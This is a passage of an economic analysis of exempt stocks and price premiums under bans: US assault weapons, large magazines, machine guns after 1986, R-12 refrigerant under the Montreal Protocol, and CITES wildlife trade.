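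The researchers also worried about theft. A dealer who paid too much for exempt guns might sell them illegally and report them stolen. Their 1997 report found that assault weapons had risen by 3% as a share of stolen semi-automatic and automatic guns. The 1999 paper revised this to a decline of about 14% as a share of stolen semi-automatics. Either figure rules out a large flow of guns through real or invented thefts, if owners reported those thefts.

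From these facts, Roth and Koper inferred that most of the surplus was still with dealers and collectors. They didn't survey owners or count dealers' stock, but few of the guns had turned up in police hands or theft reports. The timing of rifle traces also fits their inference. Traces of assault rifles fell by 21% in 1994, when speculators were bidding up the price, even though a change in federal practice raised the number of all traces by 53%. Assault rifle traces then rose by 8% in 1995. These percentages are based on 600 to 800 rifles a year, and the 1995 count may include some legal near-copies with the same names.

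The government tightened the licensing of gun dealers in 1994, which could also have reduced criminal use of assault weapons. The number of licensed dealers fell from about 281,000 in January 1994 to 124,000 by December 1996, and some of those who left may have been selling to criminals. But their departure would have reduced criminal use of all guns, and the estimate of 9% to 10% already allows for the general decline. The licensing change could explain the extra fall only if criminals had relied on these dealers more for assault weapons than for other guns.

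The use of assault weapons in crime continued to decline after prices had settled. Assault weapons made up 5.4% of traced guns in 1992–93 and 1.6% in 2001–02, according to Koper and colleagues, though part of that fall came from police tracing many more ordinary guns. In six cities with local data, the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons fell by between 17% and 72%. Most of the fall was in assault pistols, and there was no clear decline in assault rifles.

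People who hold guns as an investment have a reason not to sell them cheaply to criminals, so hoarding can briefly help a ban achieve its purpose. But once they give up hope of a higher price, they may sell to anyone willing to buy.

### Rushes before other bans

There was a similar rush before the import ban of 1989. In 1988, American importers applied for licences to bring in about 44,000 assault rifles. In the three months before the ban, they applied at a yearly rate of 456,000, according to the Urban Institute report. That is about 114,000 rifles in three months, though not all of them necessarily arrived. Output at Intratec and SWD also peaked in 1989, although the import ban didn't apply to guns made in the United States. The companies or their customers may have expected Congress to go further.

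State laws still give buyers time to stock up. In June 2025 Rhode Island passed a ban on selling many semi-automatic rifles from 1 July 2026, and let people keep those they already owned. Buyers had about a year between enactment and cutoff, compared with none in 1994. The FBI's monthly counts of background checks could show a rush in such a state. They separate handguns from long guns but don't distinguish banned rifles from hunting rifles, and a single check can cover several guns. A jump in long-gun checks that didn't occur in neighbouring states would be good evidence of early buying, but wouldn't show how many exempt rifles people bought.

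Wildlife traders also get advance warning. Most countries belong to CITES, a treaty that bans commercial trade in the most threatened species and allows trade in some others with permits. A country that wants to move a species from the permit list to the banned list must normally propose this at least 150 days before a conference of the members, and the change takes effect 90 days after the conference. Traders therefore normally have at least 240 days to keep buying and shipping legally.

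In *Can bans stimulate wildlife trade?*, Rivalan, Delmas and colleagues (2007) argue that last-minute bans of this kind can increase trade. A summary on the blog The Student Zone (2007) quotes their finding that a move to the stricter list "is associated with a spike in trade volumes". They warn that a ban may then drive the trade underground, and recommend managing a species earlier and more flexibly.

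Cause and effect are harder to separate here than with guns. Governments often propose a ban because trade in a species is already growing, so volumes might have risen without the announcement. A researcher would have to check whether trade sped up after the proposal more than trade in similar species that nobody had proposed to protect. The harm also differs, because a factory that doubles its output of rifles adds to the exempt stock, while a trader who collects twice as many wild animals may leave too few to breed.

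Manufacturers can have another reason to produce more before a restriction, which is that later limits may depend on earlier output. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that industry used in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricted them, set each country's limit as a percentage of its 1986 output. Suppose a treaty will limit a country to half its output in a baseline year. Raising baseline output from 100 tonnes to 120 would raise the later limit from 50 tonnes a year to 60, so the extra production can benefit manufacturers even if nobody stores any of it.

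Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, looked for signs of this. World output of the two main CFCs fell by about 3.5% a year from 1974 to 1982, after the first warnings about ozone. It then grew by about 6% a year from 1983 to 1987, while governments were negotiating. The change of direction is suggestive, but other things also affect demand for refrigerants, so the study modelled production as a game between the United States and the other main producers, largely in Europe and Japan. Each side chose its output partly in response to what it expected the other to make. For the United States, the equation was

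US output = *b*₀ + (*b*₁ + *b*₂ × 1975–82 + *b*₃ × 1983–87) × output elsewhere + *b*₄ × oil price + *b*₅ × US GDP + error

The terms "1975–82" and "1983–87" equal 1 in those years and 0 in all others. The oil price stands in for production costs and GDP for demand. Before 1975, an extra tonne made elsewhere was associated with a change of *b*₁ tonnes in American output. During the negotiations, the change was *b*₁ + *b*₃ tonnes. A positive *b*₃ would mean that American producers had begun to match foreign increases more aggressively. A second equation did the same for the other countries.

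Auffhammer and colleagues found that the two sides responded differently and that world production rose on net. The evidence is thin because the negotiating period has only five yearly observations and the study had to treat many countries as one player. Producers also couldn't be certain in 1986 that negotiators would choose that year as the baseline. But from March 1985, when 43 countries agreed to negotiate a binding treaty by 1987, producers could reasonably guess that recent output would count.

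Gun makers in 1994 had no reason to raise sales to earn a larger quota, because Congress didn't give them quotas based on past sales. If a chip rule gave companies an allowance of ungoverned accelerators in proportion to the number they already had, buyers would want more chips before the cutoff date even if they expected no shortage or price premium.

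## Stocks that could and could not grow: magazines and machine guns

The 1994 law that banned assault weapons also banned large ammunition magazines, the spring-loaded boxes that feed cartridges into a gun. Factories could no longer make magazines of more than ten rounds for civilians, but people could keep and sell any that existed on 13 September 1994. They could also import old ones, so the exempt stock in the United States could keep growing after that date. The stock of civilian machine guns, by contrast, has been shrinking since 19 May 1986, when the federal government stopped registering new ones to private owners.

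The two stocks also differ greatly in size. Americans had at least 25 million large magazines in the mid-1990s, but fewer than 200,000 machine guns that private owners could legally trade. Differences in their prices therefore partly reflect how scarce each was to begin with.

### Telling old magazines from new ones

Police forces could still buy new large magazines, so the government needed a way to tell these from the exempt older ones. *Implementation of Public Law 103–322* (1995), a rule from the federal firearms bureau (ATF), required makers to mark each new magazine with a serial number and the words "restricted law enforcement/government use only". Older magazines generally had no serial number, so a new one made without the markings looked old and therefore exempt.

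In a criminal case, the government had to prove a magazine's age, as the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm pointed out when comparing the law with a stricter bill (NRA-ILA, 2012). Importers had to certify that their magazines predated the ban, but Koper and colleagues note that American officials could hardly check this. Nobody knows how many new magazines entered the country as old ones.

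The Austrian pistol maker Glock prepared for the ban by running its factory in three shifts a day, seven days a week, to stockpile pistols and magazines. The journalist Paul Barrett describes this in WGBH's *How the Glock Became America's Weapon of Choice* (2013) and says the stockpile's value "skyrocketed" once the law passed. Glock also encouraged police departments to trade in their old equipment. The departments could lawfully replace their large magazines with new ones, and the old magazines went to civilians through the used-gun market. The police exemption thus added to the civilian supply without anyone making or importing an exempt magazine.

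### Magazine prices from 1992 to 1998

Koper and colleagues tracked magazine prices in advertisements that eleven distributors placed in *Shotgun News* between April 1992 and December 1998. They used one issue from each quarter, except in the second half of 1996, when they couldn't obtain any. This gave them 1,277 advertisements for magazines for eight makes of handgun and 674 for magazines for four types of rifle. They ran a separate regression for each group, much like the earlier ones for rifle prices, but also controlled for the magazine's capacity.

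The table shows the results with the 1994 price set to 100, next to the firearms bureau's import figures. The price indexes come from rounded coefficients, so they may be off by a point.

| Year | Handgun magazine price | Rifle magazine price | Magazines imported | Imports approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 83 | 62 | – | – |
| 1993 | 68 | 58 | – | – |
| 1994 | 100 | 100 | 67,000 | 78,000 |
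| 1995 | 155 | 78 | 4,000 | 2.1 million |
| 1996 | 134 | 89 | 280,000 | 2.8 million |
| 1997 | 143 | 73 | 100,000 | 1.9 million |
| 1998 | 122 | 64 | 337,000 | 20.8 million |
| 1999 | – | – | 3.7 million | 13.3 million |
| 2000 | – | – | 346,000 | 6.3 million |

The price of handgun magazines rose nearly 50% in 1994 and another 56% in 1995. It then fell unevenly, and in 1998 it was still nearly 80% higher than in 1993. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the increase, because prices had dipped in 1993. The 1998 price was about 48% higher than the 1992 price.

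Rifle magazine prices peaked in 1994, and by 1998 they were only 4% higher than in 1992 and 12% higher than in 1993. Koper and colleagues describe the rise in 1994 as "over 40%", but their regression implies about 73%. The regression predicts the logarithm of the price, and the coefficient for 1993 is −0.55, so the 1993 price was *e*^(−0.55), or 58%, of the 1994 price. An increase from 58 to 100 is a rise of 73%. The lower figure seems to be the same gap expressed as a percentage of the 1994 price. Rifle magazine prices therefore rose more sharply than handgun magazine prices in the year of the ban, but then lost almost all of the gain.

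### Why rifle magazines became cheap again

Koper and colleagues suggest that imports and military surplus brought rifle magazine prices down. About 788,000 old magazines entered the country from 1994 to 1998, and nearly two-thirds held 20 rounds or more, so most were probably for rifles. Surplus American military magazines also fitted the AR-15 and the Mini-14. By contrast, Ruger, Sig Sauer and Glock had sold all or nearly all of their new large handgun magazines by 1995. Even Glock's round-the-clock production seems to have lasted only about a year. Its magazines cost about 50% more than Beretta's of the same capacity.

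Surplus magazines fit the timing of the price changes better than imports do. Rifle magazine prices fell by 22% in 1995, when importers brought in fewer than 4,000 magazines of all kinds, and partly recovered in 1996, when they brought in 280,000. The end of the buying rush could also explain much of the fall, as it does for the rifles themselves. Koper and colleagues had no count of the surplus magazines, so they couldn't test either explanation.

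Demand probably differed too. People who buy handguns for self-defence or crime may care more about capacity than target shooters and hunters do. Handgun makers had also been promoting larger magazines for years. Of the handguns that owners acquired in 1993 and 1994, 38% came with magazines of ten or more rounds, compared with 14% of those acquired earlier.

The number of possible buyers for old magazines could keep growing after the ban because the magazines fitted new guns. Intratec replaced its banned TEC-9 pistol with a similar one called the AB-10, for "After Ban", and sold it with old 32-round TEC-9 magazines. The Violence Policy Center's *VPC Releases Gun Industry Ads Exposing Giant Assault Weapon Loophole* (1998) describes this practice as part of a campaign against the exemption.

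Still, handgun magazines never became hard to find. In 1997 and 1998 the researchers counted about 103 advertisements per issue for the handgun magazines in their sample, up from about 25 in earlier years. Some of that increase may have come from their staff overlooking fewer advertisements in the later issues.

The biggest shipments arrived after the price series ends. Importers brought in 4 million magazines in 1999 and 2000, and more than two-thirds held 11 to 19 rounds, the usual range for handguns. If handgun magazines were still scarce in 1998, these shipments probably lowered their price.

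Importers brought in 4.8 million magazines from 1994 to 2000, or about one for every five guns that had a large magazine when the ban began. Over the same years the government approved imports of 47.2 million. Importers may have requested permission for more magazines than they had found, in case others turned up, so the approvals are poor evidence of what arrived. NRA-ILA (2015) cites Charles Schumer, the ban's sponsor in the House, for a figure of 50 million magazines imported over ten years. That is close to the number approved by 2000, so it may count approvals rather than imports.

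Import approvals rose elevenfold in 1998. In March of that year, Senator Dianne Feinstein and other legislators prepared a bill to ban the sale and import of large magazines, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Feinstein Seeks to Close Loophole in Gun Law*. Importers may have wanted permits before Congress could act, but we can't tell from yearly totals whether they applied before or after the bill was announced. The bill never became law.

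### A cheap part for an expensive gun

In 1992 and 1993 a TEC-9 pistol typically cost $260 in a shop, while distributors advertised its 30- to 36-round magazines for an average of $16.50. Doubling the price of the magazine would raise the combined cost of $276.50 by only 6%, while doubling the price of the pistol would raise it by 94%. Koper and colleagues argue that someone who can afford the gun will probably buy the magazine even at a much higher price.

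Suppose buyers always want one magazine with each pistol, and that sales fall by 1% when the combined price of the two rises by 1%. Doubling the magazine's price would then reduce sales by only about 6%. The real response would be larger, because some buyers would accept a ten-round magazine and others would do without spares. But when demand is this insensitive to price, even a small shortage can raise the premium considerably. In the collectibles model described earlier, insensitive demand also makes the price of a shrinking stock climb faster.

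It also means that a higher price does little to keep large magazines away from criminals.

### Criminal use

Criminal use of large magazines held steady or rose through the late 1990s. The federal tracing system didn't record magazine size, so Koper and colleagues used police records from four places.

| Records | Share with large magazines before the ban | Share after the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Baltimore, all recovered guns | 13.5% (1993) | 10.3% (2002–03) |
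| Baltimore, guns from violent crimes | 14.0% (1993) | 13.7% (2002–03) |
| Milwaukee, guns from murder cases | 21% (1991–93) | 32% (1995–98) |
| Anchorage, handguns sent for testing | 26% (1992–93) | 22% (1995–2002) |
| Louisville, guns sent for testing | No data | 24% (1996–2000) |

The decline for all guns in Baltimore is statistically clear, but guns from violent crimes show almost no change. The Anchorage figures are based on small numbers and varied widely, from 18% just after the ban to 30% in 1999–2000 and back to 19%. In most of these places the share rose between 1995 and 1998 as magazines got cheaper, so criminals may have responded a little to price, but the data show no increase after the large imports of 1999.

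Virginia's records are much more extensive, covering more than 100,000 guns from over 200 police departments. *Va. data show drop in criminal firepower during assault gun ban* (Fallis and Grimaldi, 2011) found that the share of seized guns with large magazines reached a low of 10% in 2004, the year the ban expired, and had risen to 22% by 2010. *During federal gun ban, data show drop in high-capacity magazines*, a summary of the Washington Post's analysis by IRE, an association of investigative reporters, gives the low as 9% and says the decline began around 1998. Moody's *Large capacity magazines and homicide* found the same fall and rise in the Virginia data but no evidence that large magazines had increased murders. Koper and his co-authors also reported substantial growth in the criminal use of large magazines after the ban, according to The Trace (2019).

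Scarcity doesn't explain the decline in Virginia very well, because the decline began just before imports peaked. A more likely cause is that new guns sold after 1994 came with magazines of ten rounds or fewer, and these made up a growing share of the guns police seized. Many owners would have used whatever magazine came with the gun, even though a larger one was legal and cost little compared with the gun. Once the ban ended, makers could supply large magazines as standard again.

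### What happened when the ban expired

The federal ban lapsed on 13 September 2004. Beretta immediately offered two large magazines free with some of its guns, but few customers hurried to the shops, according to Capital News Service's *Gun sellers say post-ban dash for assault weapons has not developed* (2004). The head of one Maryland dealership said it had sold exempt magazines and rifles throughout the ban. Two months before the ban lapsed, a man in Roanoke, Virginia, paid $135 for two extended Glock magazines made before 1994, Fallis and Grimaldi report. Three nights after buying them, he fired into a crowd and killed one person.

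In April 2005, Jeff Zimba wrote in *Small Arms Review* that most magazines were at least as cheap as he could remember. The Beta C-Mag, a double drum that holds 100 rounds, was selling for under $250 again. Magazines for the German G3 rifle cost $2, down from over $45 fifteen years earlier. The earlier price predates the 1994 ban, so the fall was probably due more to military surplus than to the ban's end.

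Some rifles also became cheaper after the ban expired. Dealers interviewed for The Vindicator's *ASSAULT WEAPONS Sales see little change after federal ban expires* thought the main effect was lower prices for pre-1994 guns that collectors had hoarded. One customer in Denver paid about $1,300 for a new AR-15 after recently paying $2,000 for one made before the ban. The two rifles may have differed in other ways, and one buyer's purchases are weak evidence. But the gap of about $700 suggests that some exempt rifles had gained a premium by the ban's last years, which the price-guide figures of Koper and colleagues don't cover.

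Zimba noticed that good foreign rifles covered by the separate import ban of 1989 held their price. That ban was still in force, so importers couldn't bring in more. If people had lost interest in military-style guns, those rifles should have become cheaper too. The return of new supply therefore better explains the fall in magazine prices.

### Closing the machine gun registry

A machine gun keeps firing as long as the user holds the trigger. Since 1934, federal law has required owners to register these guns and has put a $200 tax on each transfer. In 1968 the government stopped imports of complete machine guns for private owners and held a brief amnesty for people to register guns they already had. After that, the civilian stock could grow only if American companies or hobbyists built machine guns or converted other guns. The 1986 law ended both building and conversion for private ownership.

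The registry makes it hard to pass off a new machine gun as an old one. A private buyer needs the government's approval for each purchase, and officials check the gun against their own records. "That gun really is not valuable without that paperwork," says Joy Goepfert, a Missouri gun dealer, in *This Machine Gun Merchant Sold Hundreds of Fully Automatic Weapons Last Year* (Davies, 2018).

The House added the machine gun ban to a broader gun bill on 10 April 1986, so manufacturers had less than six weeks before President Reagan signed it. Many "worked overtime making and registering machine guns", according to the firearms writer Frank Iannamico. They could add to the stock most cheaply by registering certain conversion parts, which the government had begun to treat as machine guns in their own right. One was the auto sear, a small part that lets an AR-15 fire automatically. Sellers had advertised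 auto sears for as little as $29, and a few makers registered many of them.

Buyers of registered machine guns and parts are paying mainly for the registration. A registered sear now costs more than most complete machine guns but still costs little to make, so nearly all of its price is premium. One sold for $52,515 in May 2026, the highest price that month on the auction site GunBroker (2026). In the same month, a Colt lower receiver, the registered part of the rifle that houses the trigger, sold for $33,025, while a complete Colt M16 sold for $31,025.

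An owner can combine a registered part with newly made ones, which keeps it from becoming obsolete. The same registered sear, for example, works in many AR-type rifles, including current models. MAC submachine guns cost less than $200 in the 1980s and had a reputation for doing little but spraying bullets. They now sell for over $10,000. In a later article, Iannamico attributes most of the increase to Lage Manufacturing, whose replacement parts slow the rate of fire and make the guns easier to handle.

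### The price of an M16 since 1986

No official price series exists for machine guns, but dealers' recollections, old advertisements, auction estimates and recent sales give a rough one for the M16. Most of the early prices come from Iannamico. A trade association's column in Small Arms Review, *So You Want to Buy a Machine Gun*, compares 2011 prices with those of twenty years earlier. Later figures come from catalogue entries such as Rock Island Auction Company's *Colt M16 Machine gun 5.56 mm* (2015).

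The table converts these prices to 2025 dollars with the US consumer price index, and assumes 3% inflation between 2025 and May 2026.

| Date | Price | In 2025 dollars | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $500 | $1,550 | Recollection, Iannamico |
| Late 1986 | About $1,000 | $2,900 | Inferred from Iannamico's report that prices doubled |
| About 1991 | $1,500 | $3,500 | Recollection, Small Arms Review |
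| 1992 | $2,100 | $4,800 | Dealers' advertisements, Iannamico |
| 2011 | $15,000 | $21,500 | Trade association, Small Arms Review |
| April 2015 | $16,000–25,000 | $22,000–34,000 | Estimate, Rock Island Auction Company |
| May 2021 | $30,000–50,000 | $36,000–60,000 | Estimate, Rock Island Auction Company |
| May 2022 | $25,000–37,500 | $28,000–41,000 | Estimate, Rock Island Auction Company |
| August 2023 | $37,500–55,000 | $39,000–58,000 | Estimate, Rock Island Auction Company |
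| December 2024 | $25,000–37,500 | $26,000–38,000 | Estimate, Rock Island Auction Company |
| May 2025 | $30,000–45,000 | $30,000–45,000 | Estimate, Rock Island Auction Company |
| May 2026 | $31,025 | $30,000 | Completed sale, GunBroker |

Prices doubled almost at once in 1986. Iannamico calls the gains of the next few years modest. They were small in dollars compared with later gains, but the price of an M16 had roughly doubled again by 1992. The lower figure for about 1991 may be for used rifles, since the 1992 advertisements were for new ones.

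Few people in those years knew that a private citizen could own a machine gun, and buyers had to look for one in printed classified advertisements. The transfer tax also put people off, because it added 40% to the cost of a $500 rifle. Congress has never raised the tax, and it now adds less than 1% to the cost of an M16. Iannamico thinks the internet raised prices more than anything else did, because it let far more people learn about a stock that couldn't grow.

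Prices fell after the financial crisis of 2008. A December 2010 column in Small Arms Review describes a friend's collection that had lost over 40% of its value in a few years, and mentions panic sales. Frank Goepfert told Davies that he bought guns from people who had lost jobs or business in the recession. The fixed supply didn't keep prices up when many owners needed cash at once and fewer people could afford an expensive hobby.

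The same column gives a government count of 182,619 machine guns that private owners could trade, and dates it to November 2007. The same trade association's 2011 column gives an identical number for November 2009, so at least one date is probably wrong. Frank Goepfert says there were 250,000 in 1986. If he is right, the stock shrank by an average of between 1.3% and 1.5% a year. Police seized some of the guns, and both the association and Goepfert tell of a widow who had the government destroy her late husband's collection.

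Attrition that slow can't explain the rise in price unless buyers hardly respond to price. In the collectibles model, the price would rise by 1.5% a year with annual attrition of 1.5%, an elasticity of 1 and a constant number of buyers. The M16's price has risen by about 6% a year above inflation since late 1986. Growth in the number and wealth of buyers probably explains most of the difference.

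### Machine guns compared with shares

A rifle that rose from $1,500 to $15,000 in the twenty years to 2011 returned about 12% a year. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, returned about 8% a year over the same period, with dividends reinvested. The trade association told readers in its column to "buy now". From 2011 to May 2026 the M16 returned about 5% a year, while shares returned about 15% a year to the end of 2025.

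Shares also did better over the whole period. An M16 bought for $1,000 in late 1986, after prices had doubled, was worth about $31,000 by May 2026, a return of 9% a year. If invested in the S&P 500 at the end of 1986, $1,000 would have grown to about $60,000 by the end of 2025, or 11% a year. Someone who paid $500 for an M16 just before the registry closed would have roughly matched the shares, so much of early owners' gain came from the overnight doubling.

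The gun's owner also had carrying costs, perhaps paid an auctioneer's commission, and received no dividends. Some buyers accept these costs and never fire the gun, and Davies reports that a few leave it with the dealer until the price has risen enough to sell.

Most of these prices come from people who sell machine guns or write for those who do, and they have reason to remember the guns that gained the most value. The Machine Gun Price Guide, which Davies cites, also relies on dealers, auctions and gun shows. In its figures, the price of a Heckler & Koch MP5 submachine gun rose from almost $12,000 in 2003 to $42,000 in 2017, about 9% a year and close to the return on shares over those years. GunBroker's prices are from real sales, but its report lists only the month's 23 most expensive, so an M16 that sold for less than $21,675 wouldn't appear. Rock Island's catalogue estimates are guesses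 made before a sale and vary with a rifle's condition. *Top 10 Machine Guns Sold at Rock Island Auction Company* (Kolander, 2025) reports that an early rifle of this type sold for $94,000 in May 2025, but the table leaves it out because buyers valued it as a historical rarity.

Unlike some others in the trade, the machine gun writer Dan Shea (1998) advised readers to buy a gun because they wanted it, and not to put money they couldn't afford to lose into collectibles. One risk is that Congress could reopen the registry. Factories could then sell new automatic rifles for not much more than an ordinary AR-15, and a $33,000 receiver would lose most of its value.

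## A stock that is used up: R-12 refrigerant

Unlike machine guns, which can change hands for decades, a refrigerant works only until it leaks out. R-12 was the standard refrigerant in American car air conditioners until the early 1990s. Also called CFC-12, it is a CFC restricted under the Montreal Protocol, and many drivers knew it by DuPont's brand name, Freon. From 1 January 1996, American companies could no longer make or import new R-12, except for a few uses. Each recharge after that date used up part of the exempt stock, so how fast the stock shrank depended mainly on how many old cars were on the road and how badly they leaked.

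### Why car owners kept buying it

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that 90 million American cars would still have air conditioners filled with CFCs when CFC production ended, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deep-Sixing CFCs*. Lieberman (1994) reports in *The High Cost of Cool* that these systems usually ran without trouble for a few years, then needed service every two or three years, most often because refrigerant had leaked. A refill could take three pounds of refrigerant.

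Owners of cars built for R-12 had to convert them before using R-134a, the refrigerant that most new cars used by 1994. R-134a doesn't work with the mineral oil in an R-12 system, so a mechanic had to flush out the oil and replace the hoses, seals and several other parts. Lieberman put the average cost of a conversion at $433, when a refill with R-12 cost about $100.

Like a pistol magazine, R-12 was a fairly cheap item that kept an expensive one useful. Even at $35 a pound, three pounds cost $105, while a car with a broken air conditioner lost several hundred dollars of resale value. Most owners therefore had good reason to pay several times the old price.

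The rules did discourage people from servicing their own car air conditioners. Americans had bought 60 to 80 million pounds of refrigerant in small cans, and the government now banned those cans. Only trained mechanics could buy R-12, so a driver who had once topped up the air conditioner for a few dollars had to pay a repair shop.

### Prices from the 1980s to 2019

No single source covers the price of R-12 over the whole period. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cost of Coolness Makes Hot Topic* gives wholesale prices for 1995 and the price one Manhattan repair shop paid. Lieberman, who wrote against the phase-out for a free-market think tank, surveyed three wholesalers near Washington. *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*, by the tax economist Boroshok, takes a range of retail prices from a trade guide. The Southeast Missourian's *Freon on its way out* (1996) gives local prices. For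 later years, the best available evidence is two pages on the trade blog RefrigerantHQ, *R-12 Refrigerant* and *R-12 Freon Refrigerant Fact Info Sheet*.

The table converts prices for 30-pound cylinders to prices per pound and adjusts for inflation with the consumer price index.

| Date | Price per pound | In 2025 dollars | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | About $1 | About $3 | Wholesale | The Christian Science Monitor |
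| March 1994 | $8–10 | $17–22 | Wholesale | Lieberman |
| Late 1994 | $20 or more | $43 or more | Probably retail | Los Angeles Times |
| Mid-1995 | $8–10 | $17–21 | Wholesale | The Christian Science Monitor |
| Mid-1995 | $13 | $28 | Paid by a repair shop | The Christian Science Monitor |
| 1996 | $28–40 | $57–82 | Retail | Boroshok |
| August 1996 | $25–35 | $50–72 | Retail | Southeast Missourian |
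| About 2014 | $17–37 | $23–50 | By the cylinder | RefrigerantHQ |
| 2019 | $20–33 | $25–42 | By the cylinder | RefrigerantHQ |

Some retail users paid up to twice the wholesale price in 1994, so comparing wholesale prices in 1995 with retail prices in 1996 would exaggerate the effect of the ban. The price of a full cylinder is a better measure. The Manhattan shop paid $400 for one in mid-1995, and a year later the retail price was between $750 and $1,000, so the price roughly doubled around the time production ended.

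The price then stopped climbing. In 2014 and 2019 a cylinder cost about as much in dollars as in 1996, which was roughly 40% less after inflation. As with machine guns, much of the gain came almost at once. Someone who bought a cylinder for $250 at wholesale in 1995 could have sold it for about three times as much a year later. Selling it in 2019 at the blog's price of $600 to $1,000 would have returned only about 4% to 6% a year, before storage costs.

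### How much of the price was tax

Congress began taxing new CFCs in 1990, at $1.37 a pound. *Imposition of tax*, the section of the tax code that sets the rate, specifies $5.35 for 1995, rising by 45 cents each year after that. Boroshok's figures for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agree. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance gives lower rates of $3.10 for 1995 and $4.90 for 1996. The $3.10 appears to be the rate that Congress had planned for 1995 before it raised the schedule in 1992.

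| Year | Tax per pound of R-12 |
|---|---|
| 1993 | $3.35 |
| 1994 | $4.35 |
| 1995 | $5.35 |
| 1996 | $5.80 |
| 2026 | $19.30 |

In 1995 a 30-pound cylinder of R-12 sold for about $250 at wholesale, of which $160.50 was tax. The refrigerant would have cost about $42 at its 1980s price, adjusted for inflation. That leaves less than $50, or about a fifth of the price, for scarcity and any other increase in costs or profits. By August 1996 the tax was only about a fifth of the retail price, so scarcity had become much more important.

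The tax didn't necessarily raise the price by its full amount, because the government was also limiting production. If a pound costs $1.40 to make and the quota is so small that users bid the price up to $8, producers keep $6.60 without a tax. A $5.35 tax reduces that to $1.25, and users still pay $8. Boroshok makes the same point, and Hammitt (2009), in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, says Congress imposed the tax partly to capture this windfall.

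But if producers don't use their whole quota, the tax does raise the price. Nobody would make R-12 for less than $1.40 plus the $5.35 tax, so the legal price couldn't stay below $6.75. The tax probably raised the price this way in 1995, when DuPont chose to produce less than its quota allowed.

### Taxing the stockpiles

An annual tax increase gives dealers an easy way to profit. A dealer could have bought R-12 in December 1993, when the tax was $3.35 a pound, and sold it in January at a price that reflected the new tax of $4.35. To prevent this, Congress also taxed existing inventories, known as floor stocks. Each 1 January, the holder owed the difference between the new rate and the tax already paid, or $1 a pound in this example.

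The Internal Revenue Code's *Definitions and special rules* applies the floor stocks tax to chemicals that someone other than the producer or importer holds "for sale or for use in further manufacture". An office building owner who stored R-12 for the building's own air conditioning would therefore not owe the tax. The IRS also exempts anyone holding less than 400 pounds, or about 13 cylinders. Producers and importers instead paid the full current rate when they sold their stock.

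Businesses kept stockpiling anyway. The taxable R-12 they reported holding rose 21%, from 41.7 million pounds on 1 January 1994 to 50.6 million pounds a year later, and the number of businesses reporting such stocks rose from 629 to 732. The tax removed the profit from buying just before a rate increase, but holders could still profit if R-12 became scarce after production ended.

The floor stocks tax became more of a burden once production stopped. Until then, a higher tax also raised the cost of new R-12, so a dealer could often recover the payment by charging more. From 1996 there was no new legal supply for the tax to make more expensive, and the tax added 45 cents a pound each year to the cost of holding R-12. That is slightly less than 2% a year on R-12 worth $25 a pound. It would encourage a large holder to sell somewhat sooner, but wouldn't outweigh the hope of a big price rise.

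### Stockpiles and the last year of production

The government worried that there would be too little R-12. DuPont, the largest American producer, had planned to stop making CFCs at the end of 1994, a year before the deadline. In 1993 the Clinton administration persuaded the company to continue through 1995. The Los Angeles Times reported that many users were also building up their own reserves.

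According to Boroshok, companies had stockpiled between 90 and 150 million pounds of CFCs for air conditioners by about the end of production, and there was no shortage. Yet the article gives a retail price of $28 to $40 a pound. This may be because chemical, car and packaging manufacturers held about 90% of the stockpile and had already committed it to large customers under long-term contracts. Small companies had to compete for the remaining 10%, which would be 9 to 15 million pounds.

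The sharp rise in 1996 also suggests that many buyers had misjudged the market. If everyone in 1995 had expected the price to double within a year, hoarders would have kept buying until it was already much higher. But the wholesale price stayed at $8 to $10 a pound from March 1994 to mid-1995, even though the tax rose by $1. Before tax, the price therefore fell from $3.65–$5.65 a pound to $2.65–$4.65 as the end of production approached.

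The high price soon attracted thieves, who took 400 cylinders worth at least $300,000 at retail from a Ford warehouse in Mississippi in July 1996. Police recovered most of the cylinders within two weeks.

### Smuggled refrigerant

Much of the unexpected supply was illegal. Developing countries could keep making CFCs for another ten years, and Russian factories were still producing them. A smuggler who avoided the American tax could undercut legal sellers and still make a large profit. In 1996 a shop in Belize advertised 30 pounds of R-12 for the equivalent of about $50, when the same amount cost at least $750 in the United States.

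Mahoney (1999), in *How much CFC-12 is actually left?*, reports an estimate made for the EPA that smugglers brought in 15 to 30 million pounds of R-12 during 1994 and 1995. American producers and importers reported taxable R-12 sales and use of about 124 million pounds in those two years. On these figures, the illegal supply was 12% to 24% of the legal supply. The available estimates conflict, and others were higher. One from industry and government in 1995 put illegal imports of all CFCs at 40 million pounds a year.

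DuPont noticed that R-12 was selling for less than the company thought it cost to produce legally. A price war followed, and DuPont decided not to produce its full quota for 1995. The government, fearing a shortage, had asked DuPont to stay in the business, but smugglers were supplying some of the same customers more cheaply.

Low prices also gave owners less reason to convert their equipment. DuPont complained that smuggling was slowing the move to new refrigerants, though it sold those refrigerants and stood to gain from the switch. Smuggled R-12 could be dirty enough to damage an air conditioner, so cautious mechanics had reason to pay more to a supplier they trusted.

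Enforcement became harder after the government lifted its import quota on used CFCs on 1 January 1994. Some importers avoided the quota on new CFCs by passing off new refrigerant as used, much as makers of new magazines could pass them off as old ones. The EPA began requiring importers to get permission for each shipment and show where the material had come from. It also formed a task force with the customs service and the IRS, and in March 1995 prosecutors won their first jury conviction for CFC smuggling under the Clean Air Act.

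Illegal imports fell by half in 1996 and 1997, which Mahoney's article attributes to enforcement. That explanation is plausible because the end of legal production had made smuggling more profitable, which should otherwise have increased it. The decline probably contributed to the 1996 price rise, but it came so close to the end of production that the two effects are hard to separate.

### How long the stock could last

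The EPA's report estimated US demand for R-12 at 27 million pounds for one year in the late 1990s. Vehicles accounted for 83% of this, or about 22 million pounds. Chillers, the large cooling machines in office buildings, accounted for another 4%, and most of the rest came from shops, cold stores and factories. The report's estimates of how much R-12 remained were much less certain, with the highest more than twice the lowest.

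The number of users matters as much as the size of the stock. Let *S* be the stock, *C* the amount people use per year at the start and *d* the yearly rate at which use falls. Total future use is then *C*/*d*. If the stock is larger than that, it never runs out. If it is smaller, it lasts

*T* = −ln(1 − *dS*/*C*)/*d*

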